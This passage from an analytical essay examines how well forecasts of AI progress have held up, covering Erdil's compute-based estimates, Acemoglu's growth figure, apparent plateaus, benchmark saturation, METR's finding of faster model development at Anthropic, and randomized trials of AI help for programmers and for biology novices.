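Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have also reported new advances in mathematics. *Quo Vadis?* concludes that the view that AI merely reproduces existing knowledge has become harder to defend in its original form.

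### Two unpublished papers

Agents did much worse at original AI research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation, and each paper's authors graded the output. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

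Two failures are very little evidence about how often agents would succeed. By the method used earlier for a score of 0 out of 50, they are compatible with a true success rate as high as 78%. The graders might also have been hard on an approach that differed from their own. But they knew the questions unusually well, and the agents could not look up the answers because the papers were unpublished.

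Kirgis and colleagues chose this design partly because ordinary peer review is overstretched and inconsistent. These flaws also make AISI's other sign of original insight, having AI-written papers accepted by top journals, less reliable. If reviewers' decisions depend heavily on luck, a developer who submits enough papers will eventually get one accepted.

The contrast between mathematics and AI research fits another limitation on AISI's list, the difficulty of training models on tasks whose results are hard to verify. Software can often check a proof, but no program can decide whether a set of experiments has answered an open question well. AISI listed original insight as a separate limitation, but much of the lack of insight that remained by late 2026 may have been a result of this difficulty with verification.

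*Current Limitations of LLMs* makes a different complaint about creativity, which is that separate copies of a model keep converging on the same ideas. This matters less in mathematics, where one correct proof is enough, than in a research field that needs people to try different approaches.

### Three descriptions of what computers could do

In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, discusses several forecasts that started from existing abilities. Erdil thinks the forecasters all wrongly assume that the tasks easiest for AI in future will be those that resemble what it already does.

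One of his examples is a 2013 paper by Frey and Osborne on which jobs computers could take over. They wrote that a computer could do a task only if a programmer could write rules for every contingency. They therefore expected computers to do best at tasks where success was measurable and easy for people to evaluate. Deep learning proved the premise wrong, because models learned to do many tasks for which nobody could write the rules.

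The conclusion has held up better than the premise. In 2026, models progressed faster on proofs than on research questions, as expected if easily evaluated tasks come first. Erdil accepts that clear criteria still matter, but for the different reason that they make reinforcement learning easier. However, anyone who applied the 2013 rule strictly would not have expected models to hold conversations or generate images, because neither has a simple measure of success.

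In the 2010s the most successful AI systems learned from examples labelled with the right answers, and a popular book from that time described AI as a technology for making prediction cheap. Erdil's claim that generative AI overturned this view seems too harsh, because language models learn by predicting the next token and the book did expect prediction to have surprising uses. But the book was weak as a forecast because it gave readers no way to work out that models trained to predict text would write computer programs and mathematical proofs.

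Erdil's last example from before language models is a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016, listing what AI could and couldn't do. Neither side of the table includes question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics. Ng was describing the systems of the time, so these omissions aren't failed predictions. But a forecaster who relied on the table would have overlooked these tasks, whether by extending what AI could do or by tracking what it lacked.

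### Acemoglu's estimate of 0.7%

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by 0.7% over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the calculation from four inputs.

- Language models could affect about 20% of tasks in the United States, weighted by wages.
- It would be worth automating 23% of those, a share taken from a study of computer vision.
- Automation would cut the labour cost of these tasks by about 30%.
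- Labour makes up about half of the tasks' total cost, so the total saving is 15%.

Multiplying the first two inputs, 0.20 × 0.23, gives the share of tasks that become cheaper, 4.6%. If a task costs 15% less, the same money buys 1/0.85 times as much of it, a gain of 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives Erdil's total of 0.8%. Multiplying by the 15% saving instead gives 0.69%, which probably explains the difference from Acemoglu's figure.

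The 20% figure is the input that most clearly holds abilities fixed. It comes from a 2023 study of language models, and the calculation applies it to a period ending in about 2034. Erdil calls the result reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models, but he expects AI to take on many tasks that no current system can do.

The same formula gives very different results if the first two inputs change.

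| Tasks AI could affect | Share worth automating | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 0.8% |
| 100% | 23% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 100% | 3.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 17.6% |

Even if AI could do every task in the economy, the formula would still give only about 4% if 23% of tasks were worth automating. Acemoglu could therefore reply that new abilities alone don't overturn the estimate, because firms also have to find them worth using. AISI likewise expects that AI might be technically able to automate most cognitive labour long before firms do so.

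The study behind the 23% figure supports this reply, since it found that most of the tasks computer vision could do were still not worth automating. But the figure may not apply to language models, because a firm often has to build or adapt a vision system for a single job, while it can use one general model for many jobs and spread the cost across them.

Video tasks could also become worth automating because costs fall, even if models get no better at understanding video. *Current Limitations of LLMs* estimates that processing an hour of high-definition video at 60 frames a second takes 432 million tokens, which costs about $2,160 at $5 per million tokens. If the price fell tenfold, the same hour would cost about $216. If the task needed only one frame a second, it would cost about $36 even at the old price.

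A better model could also raise the 30% saving on labour, because people would spend less time checking its work. So the assumption of fixed technology affects the whole calculation, although new abilities would affect the 20% most directly. Nobody can score the headline forecast until the 2030s, and low growth before then wouldn't show whether AI lacked the abilities or firms were slow to use them.

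### Erdil's argument from the brain

Erdil thinks extrapolation often works best for predicting the rate of progress on tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence. For tasks that AI can't do, or does very poorly, he recommends reasoning from the computation, data and training signals they require. He expects most of AI's future economic value to come from these tasks, so he thinks anyone who only extrapolates will badly underestimate AI's effects.

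His example of a bad extrapolation is a straight line through the very low scores that current systems would get on remote work or robotics. Such a line might put success decades or even centuries away.

The human brain shows that a physical system can do these tasks with limited resources. Erdil lists four resources that should be enough to build a neural network that can do any cognitive task a person can.

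1. About 10^15 arithmetic operations a second to run it, a common estimate for the brain.
2. About 10^24 operations to train it, because a person lives for roughly a billion (10^9) seconds by the age of 30.
3. A learning algorithm that fits in much less than 100 megabytes, the limit set by the human genome, and that takes much less than 10^45 operations to find. The second limit is a physical bound on how much useful computation could have taken place during evolution.
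4. As much training data as a person receives in a lifetime.

Erdil says that developers already have the first, second and fourth for most tasks but lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. To estimate when they will find one, he assumes that all AI work so far has used at most 10^30 operations and that the discovery will take between 10^30 and 10^45, with each of the 15 tenfold steps in that range equally likely. If total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those steps, so the chance of finding the algorithm by then is 3/15, or 20%. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model.

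The result depends heavily on the upper limit. If the search needed at most 10^36 operations, there would be six tenfold steps instead of 15, and the chance would rise from 20% to 50% without any new evidence about AI. The limit of 10^45 is the most that evolution could have used, so it is a poor guide to how much researchers need. Giving every step the same probability also reflects ignorance, since nobody has measured the probabilities.

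The estimate also treats all the computation spent on AI as a search for better algorithms, when much of it goes into training models whose design is already settled. That is a reason to lower the 20% figure, but researchers can learn from failed experiments in ways that evolution could not, which is a reason to raise it. Erdil thinks the true chance is well above 10%, partly because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation, but he can't say how far above.

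The estimate also covers human-level AI as a whole, so it doesn't show which tasks AI will do at a human level first. To predict that, Erdil used Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with seeing and moving, which people find easy. Evolution had a very long time to refine how the brain does these tasks, but people probably have no such advantage in scientific reasoning. He therefore predicted that AI would reach human level in science before perception. The 2023 study behind Acemoglu's 20% had concluded the opposite, that tasks requiring scientific skill would tend to be hard for language models.

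By 2026 models had solved open problems in mathematics, while the best of them still misread about half of ClockBench's clocks. Erdil's argument predicts this pattern, but it is weak evidence that his method works better than extrapolation. Reasoning models had already made a large jump in mathematics by March 2025, when he wrote, and his essay includes a graph of it. Someone who extended that graph would also have expected progress in mathematics. A better test would use the brain argument to predict when AI would first succeed at a task it could not do at all in March 2025.

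### What each approach caught in 2026

AISI used both approaches within a few months. It published its list of limitations in October 2025, then its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December, which gave trends measured over two years of testing in areas such as national security. Forecasters can extrapolate from such trends. METR's long-run trend correctly predicted that models would take on much longer software tasks, though progress was faster than it predicted. But for continual learning, AISI could offer only tests of related skills and early laboratory techniques to watch.

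The list included that gap, and poor adaptability and judgement were still common complaints in the summer of 2026. It was less useful for timing because it gave no dates for most items, and its section on original insight did not indicate that models would produce new mathematics within eight months.

AISI wrote in the same document that AI already performed at expert level in mathematics and coding because developers can easily check the answers and use them as a training signal. From this and the item on original insight, a forecaster could have inferred that the first original results would probably come in subjects where a program or an expert can check them. Trends in existing abilities thus help predict which missing abilities will arrive first, at least where developers can measure success.

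It is less clear how much a success in one subject implies about others. In the comments on *Current Limitations of LLMs*, one reader argued that developers train models on whatever tests become famous, so the models become good at a few narrow sets of tasks but not at most ordinary ones. The post's author replied that models learn the whole category a problem belongs to, and that there may be only a few dozen such categories. GPT-6 Astra's ten results came from several distant branches of mathematics and computer science, which is too wide a range to fit the reader's description. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do all the engineering of a research project without making progress on its question, so a category that includes difficult proofs need not include research in general.

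## Apparent plateaus and the date of the assessment

People who make forecasts during a plateau, when measured ability stops rising or rises much more slowly, usually expect little from the next model. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, commentators have announced a plateau in language models at least three times, in early 2024, late 2024 and August 2025. Epoch AI's capability index gives a rough record of progress around those dates. The values come from different editions of the index, so small differences between them are unreliable.

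| Earlier model | Later model | Time between | Rise in the index | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 15 months | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 (December 2024) | 5½ months | 12 | 27 |
| o1 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 13 months | 17 | 16 |

### The year after GPT-4

In April 2024 Gary Marcus pointed out that several companies had matched GPT-4 but none had clearly passed it, and argued that language models had reached diminishing returns. The observation was accurate, since the index rose only about 4 points in the 15 months after GPT-4. This may be partly because GPT-4 was an unusually large step, and progress looks slow just after a big jump even when the long-run average is steady.

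The inference proved wrong. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data to December 2025, found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes the irony that this faster trend began while people were saying that initial training had hit a wall.

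Nobody could have detected the change that April, because one or two new models would have fitted either trend. Even a year later, METR's first hint of a speed-up in 2024 was based on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

### The reports of late 2024

In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up initial training had levelled off.

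Outsiders couldn't check these claims, but later data support them. Models without reasoning have gained only about 6 index points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models. The mistake was to generalize from one way of improving AI to AI as a whole. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, was two months old at the time, and the full o1 and the preview of o3 followed within about six weeks.

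Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a speed-up by fitting eight curves to four measures of ability. The curves ranged from a single straight line to one that goes to infinity at a finite date. The researchers backtested each curve repeatedly, adding one more data point to the fit each time.

A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, was the best fit overall on three of the measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a combination of mathematics tests. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

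The fourth measure came from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems, and a single straight line fitted its results best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts and no external tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in the pace of progress would be hard to detect. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

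A one-off jump could also explain why the trend seems to bend in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Suppose ability rises by 6 points a year until September, jumps by 4 points, and then rises by 14 points a year. A forecaster who fits two lines that have to meet will extend the second line backwards until it reaches the first. The 4-point gap closes at 8 points a year (14 − 6), so the lines meet six months earlier, in March. A jump of this size is realistic, because o1-mini scored about 4 points above the middle of the range that Epoch AI calculated for a model without reasoning. The April date may therefore result from the fitting method rather than from anything that happened that spring.

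### The reception of GPT-5

GPT-5's name led people to expect a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. When the model came out in August 2025, Marcus called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming, and Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker what would follow if AI didn't get much better.

GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4 on the index, but the public had already had o1 for eight months and o3 for almost four, so the gain over the latest available models was small. GPT-5 scored about 8 points above o1, compared with the 10 expected over eight months at the trend rate of 15 points a year. The 2-point difference is too small to distinguish from error in the scores. Over the following 13 months, progress was slightly faster than the trend, at about 16 points a year.

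### How a flat line can arise without a slowdown

Measurement error alone can make progress seem to stop. Suppose ability rises steadily by 15 points a year and each model's score has a standard error of 2 points. Two models released two months apart should differ by 2.5 points on average, but the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. The later model will therefore score no higher than the earlier one about 19% of the time.

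| Months between releases | Expected gain | Chance of no gain if progress continues | Chance of no gain if progress has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 points | 19% | 50% |
| 4 | 5 points | 4% | 50% |
| 6 | 7.5 points | 0.4% | 50% |

A test is only 2.7 times as likely to show no gain after two months if progress has stopped as if it has continued. After six months, it is about 125 times as likely. If developers release a model every two months, a year of steady progress will include, on average, about one release that shows no gain over the last.

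A partial slowdown takes longer to detect. If progress fell from 15 points a year to 7.5, two models would have to be released nine months apart before the shortfall was twice the error in the difference between their scores. The real error is probably larger than this example assumes, because models released at the same time also differ in ability.

Gaps between releases have a similar effect. A chart of the best score to date stays flat until someone releases a better model, so frequent small releases look like faster progress than rare large ones. Epoch AI checked for this by drawing a straight line between successive record scores instead of carrying the old record forward, and its conclusions held. But forecasters in the middle of a gap can't use this correction, because it requires the score of the next release.

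### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

Scores can also stop rising because a benchmark has no room left. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks, drawn mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. For each one they calculated

S = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the estimated error in the difference between them. S is near 1 when the top five models' scores are too close to tell the models apart. S was at least 0.7, which the researchers call high saturation, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks. It was at least 0.9 on 14 of those 29.

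The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers estimated the error. Benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, so to stop the largest from dominating, the researchers used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. Suppose the top five scores on a 400-question benchmark run from 90% down to 85%. With the square root, 20, SE is about 10 percentage points and S is 0.79, whereas using all 400 questions gives an SE of 2.3 points and an S of 0.01.

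When Akhtar and colleagues tried other settings, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% to 48% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated.

The formula also does not account for how high the scores are, so five models that all score 30% look as saturated as five that all score 95%. The researchers call the first case stagnation and acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation. The difference matters for forecasting because a test has little left to measure when models score 95%, while at 30% a new kind of model may raise scores again, as happened on ARC-AGI-1.

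Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, but the difference could be due to chance. Keeping the questions private didn't appear to reduce saturation, though only four of the benchmarks were private. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because having more questions makes the standard error in the formula smaller.

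Akhtar and colleagues also mention the effect of faulty questions on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed, out of the benchmark's 500, and found that at least 59.4% of them (82 tasks) had tests that rejected correct code. A model that always wrote correct code could therefore stall at around 84%.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* compares models' written solutions, which can sometimes show whether models are still improving on a saturated test. But in mathematics and science, this method did no better than the saturated scores alone in four of the ten periods the researchers checked. Its errors were also three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science when the researchers removed the models' reasoning, which many companies don't reveal.

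### Progress hidden inside Anthropic

People can also make the opposite mistake and see a steady pace when progress has sped up. Developers have unreleased models, so public scores may miss the most recent changes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study of this problem so far.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concludes, in passages that the blogger thezvi quotes, that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at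 least on well-specified tasks. It adds that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

Three recent unreleased models made a clear difference. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Without them, thezvi points out, one could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Anthropic had estimated a factor of 1.7 in its report on Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's own figure is higher because it includes newer models, METR explains, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

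Epoch AI's public index shows hardly any speed-up over the same period, with a rise of 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, compared with an earlier trend of 15. Both results can be right if Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, or if its unreleased models were well ahead of anything the public could test.

Forecasters who knew the field well had expected less. thezvi reports that METR's team did not expect a substantial speed-up and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

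Readers can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

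Full access did not settle the matter either. Scripps News reports some disagreement within METR's team. METR disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic's public assessment had gone out of date, or had been too cautious from the start. The company has a policy threshold for AI that speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, reports that METR got a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures.

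METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market launch that it has crossed that threshold.

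### Other explanations for the factor of 1.9

The estimate changes a good deal with the method and the models included.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's estimate, without the newest models | 1.7 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| Toby Ord's estimate, allowing for a one-off jump | 1.4 |
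| Range across METR's choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives figures from earlier in 2026 that help to test this. Before the speed-up, Anthropic's scores had risen by about 15.5 points a year. Speeding up by a factor of 1.9 would mean a rise of about 29 points in a year, and by a factor of 1.4, about 22. For Ord's explanation to hold, the one-off gain would have to be the difference, 7 or 8 points.

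An estimate in the article, read by eye from Anthropic's graph, places Mythos Preview about 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months earlier. Ordinary progress would account for 2 or 3 of those points. The remaining 5 or 6 could explain most, but probably not all, of the difference between the two estimates.

In the same figures, the estimated speed-up depends heavily on when the faster period is assumed to begin. It is 1.86 times if the period begins with Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times if it begins only a few months later with Opus 4.6, because the jump to Mythos Preview then dominates a very short record. METR's study covers a longer period and more models, so its estimate is less sensitive to any single release.

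The researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores were only the part of the evidence that Anthropic had left unredacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Rodriguez adds that METR said the redacted evidence made it take the finding more seriously. This is a reason to give the estimate some extra weight, but outsiders can't tell how much.

Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check METR's result with public data. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but came away convinced.

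METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. The evidence includes an informal poll in which staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae notes that METR considered such answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual staff do.

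Forecasters can distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting change by waiting. If Anthropic's pace really has risen by a factor of 1.9, its models should gain about 29 more points on its index in the next year. If Ord is right, they should gain about 22, unless another large training run causes another jump.

### Whether a point always means the same

All these comparisons of pace assume that a one-point gain represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale. The researcher Gregory Lewis objects that no measure of AI ability has equal units in this sense. On a Celsius thermometer, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but a student who gets six exam answers right is not 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four.

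The index's units come from the logistic curve that converts benchmark scores into ability. Lewis argues that other curves can fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently. METR's time horizon has a real unit, the hour. But if ability were proportional to hours, the increase from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

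Progress that is steady on one scale can accelerate on another. Suppose three models come out a year apart with index values of 130, 140 and 150, and the time horizon doubles with every five points. If the first model has a horizon of one hour, the others have horizons of 4 and 16 hours. The index rises by 10 points each year, but the horizon grows by 3 hours in the first year and 12 in the second.

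Lewis also has a different explanation for the apparent speed-up of 2024. Researchers introduced many new benchmarks around then, mostly in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and these separate models more sharply than the older ones. METR's time-horizon scale joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, and frontier models moved from the first set to the second at about the same time. The index and the time horizon could therefore show the same bend because both scales changed at that point. WeirdML, a single test, showed no bend. Lewis considers this evidence far from conclusive, and it also fits Epoch AI's explanation.

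The index estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, which should correct for sharper tests, but only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. The sudden rise on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, after years of slow progress, is harder to attribute to the test, because the type of puzzle stayed the same. Lewis accepts that people can often rank two gaps when one is much larger than the other, and the gain during 2024 was much larger than the gains before it.

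A complete halt in progress would show on any scale, because no conversion of the scores can create a gain where there is none. A slowdown or speed-up may appear on one scale and vanish on another, so Lewis's objection applies to METR's factor of 1.9 as well as to claims of diminishing returns. Forecasters can avoid the problem by predicting, for example, when a model will first complete a particular task or how many months one company is behind another.

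### Assessing every release or waiting for a plateau

Institutes that plan detailed assessments have to decide when to carry them out. If they assess every important release, they have a baseline for the next model and can see which failures persisted and which abilities improved. But each set of results describes a model that its developer will soon replace.

If assessors wait until progress levels off, their results should stay accurate for longer, because the next model will be much like the one they tested. But they will have no equally detailed earlier measurement to compare with. Suppose they find that the best model fails 40% of a set of office tasks. The previous year's model might have failed 80% or 42%, and they couldn't tell which from the new result alone.

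Published benchmark scores rarely allow a direct comparison between old and new models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models quickly master each test, and researchers then replace it with a harder one whose scores are not comparable. A capability index can connect the old and new tests, but its overall score doesn't show which tasks a model failed. Testers can also run old models on new tasks, as METR did with 14 models in January 2026, but only while the old models remain available, and this doesn't show how people used them at the time.

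Waiting also requires the institute to recognise a plateau. If it had relied on public opinion, it would have begun its assessment in April 2024, November 2024 or August 2025. Each time, much better models would have come out within about a year, and within weeks of the November 2024 start. If it had instead required nine months of clearly slower progress, it would have avoided some false alarms, but it would also have gone nine more months without a baseline.

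A reasonable compromise is to run a small, fixed set of tasks on every release, with the same harness and several attempts, and to schedule detailed assessments in advance. A fixed schedule avoids the bias that arises when a disappointing score prompts the assessment. In the earlier example of models released two months apart, a later model that shows no gain has a score about 2 points too low on average, so the next model, two months later, will appear to gain about 4.5 points when the true gain is only 2.5.

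## How quickly a detailed study goes out of date

A detailed study of how people work with AI takes months to plan, run and write up. By the time anyone can act on it, developers have usually released better models. Two randomised trials from 2025 had this problem. In such a trial, researchers randomly assign who may use AI, or on which tasks, so that they can attribute a large enough difference in results to the AI.

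### Experienced programmers with early-2025 tools

Becker, Rush and colleagues ran the first trial for METR and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

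Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. Beforehand, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside economists forecast a cut of 39%, and outside machine-learning researchers forecast 38%. The programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they didn't misjudge AI's effect simply because they were bad at estimating their own work.

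Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers already knew the code very well and were too optimistic about AI. The projects were very large, averaging more than a million lines, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The AI was also unreliable, so programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

Several of these causes depend on the model. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed up the same people on the same projects. They also had early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution but left out tests and documentation. By the time they published in July 2025, Anthropic had released the Claude 4 models.

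### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial. METR published the results the following February (METR, 2026).

| Programmers | Tools | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
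| 10 of the original 16 | Late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | Late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later results are consistent with zero effect, but the change between the first two rows is probably not due to chance. Tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it in the first row and 0.82 times as long in the second, a fall of 31% in that ratio. If the two results are independent, the 95% interval for the fall is about 5% to 50%. The improvement could have come from better models, practice or a different choice of tasks.

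METR says its new data are an unreliable guide to the size of the effect, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One programmer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from joining. Other programmers ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

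Suppose AI halves the time for two of every six equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other four. The true time saving is 17%. If a programmer keeps one of the two tasks that AI speeds up out of the experiment, the measured saving drops to 10%, and if both stay out, it drops to zero. Better models make this underestimate worse, because people are least willing to give up AI where it helps most, so the measured benefit could shrink while the true benefit grows.

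METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates an overall speed-up of about 6% in METR's data, with a range of 5% to 25% depending on the context. Deliberately generous assumptions about the missing programmers and tasks raise the overall figure to 20%.

The study's method therefore went out of date along with its result. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that everyone has to do, and a design in which each programmer uses AI either for everything or not at all. The last option would stop programmers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

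The finding that people misjudge how AI tools affect their speed is more likely to hold for later tools than the 19% slowdown. People who had just spent many hours with the tools thought they had worked faster when they had worked more slowly, and METR still distrusts programmers' own estimates of their speed-up. That is a good reason to keep measuring, although a study of 16 people using one generation of tools can't show how large the misjudgement will be with the next.

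### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that someone could misuse. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to have access to language models and the internet and 76 to have access to the internet only. Both groups worked without instruction for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The five tasks modelled steps in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the main outcome was whether a person completed the three central tasks.

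Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The ratio between the two rates has a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

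The researchers then combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the other group. Mid-2025 models therefore probably helped beginners somewhat, but large benefits per task are unlikely.

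The models available to participants changed even during the trial. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, then got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it. By the time the paper came out in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic, which had supported the trial, complains about this delay in its announcement of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The company's models now pass most quick biology tests, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high, and better models are available by the time a laboratory study is finished.

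Quick tests can give very different results from the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The people and tasks differed from those in the trial, so the results are only loosely comparable. Still, testers who rely on computer-based tasks because they can repeat them for every model may overestimate what beginners can do in a laboratory.

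### What a later reader can still use

The internet group's results should stay useful longest because they don't depend on any AI model. Researchers could repeat only the AI half of the trial with new models and compare the results with those of the original internet group. This would require half as many people, but the new participants might differ from the original ones, so the comparison would lose the main advantage of a randomised trial.

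The bottlenecks may last too, though some may last longer than others. Both groups in the biology trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People probably learn a manual technique better by watching someone do it than by reading about it, and better biology knowledge in a model doesn't change that. However, participants struggled on one task because models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences. Hong and colleagues note that newer, specialised models make fewer such errors, so that obstacle could disappear quickly.

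More practice with AI might have helped participants, who had only four hours of training. 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. But those who used the models most did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Estimating that would need newer models, better tools and more skilled users. It is therefore not safe to assume that the upper limit of 2.62 applies in 2026.

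Both research teams also left methods that others can reuse. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which trial group had produced them. Tracking intermediate steps, as AISI does with simulated cyberattacks, was especially useful because so few participants finished.

### When the material changes and the model does not

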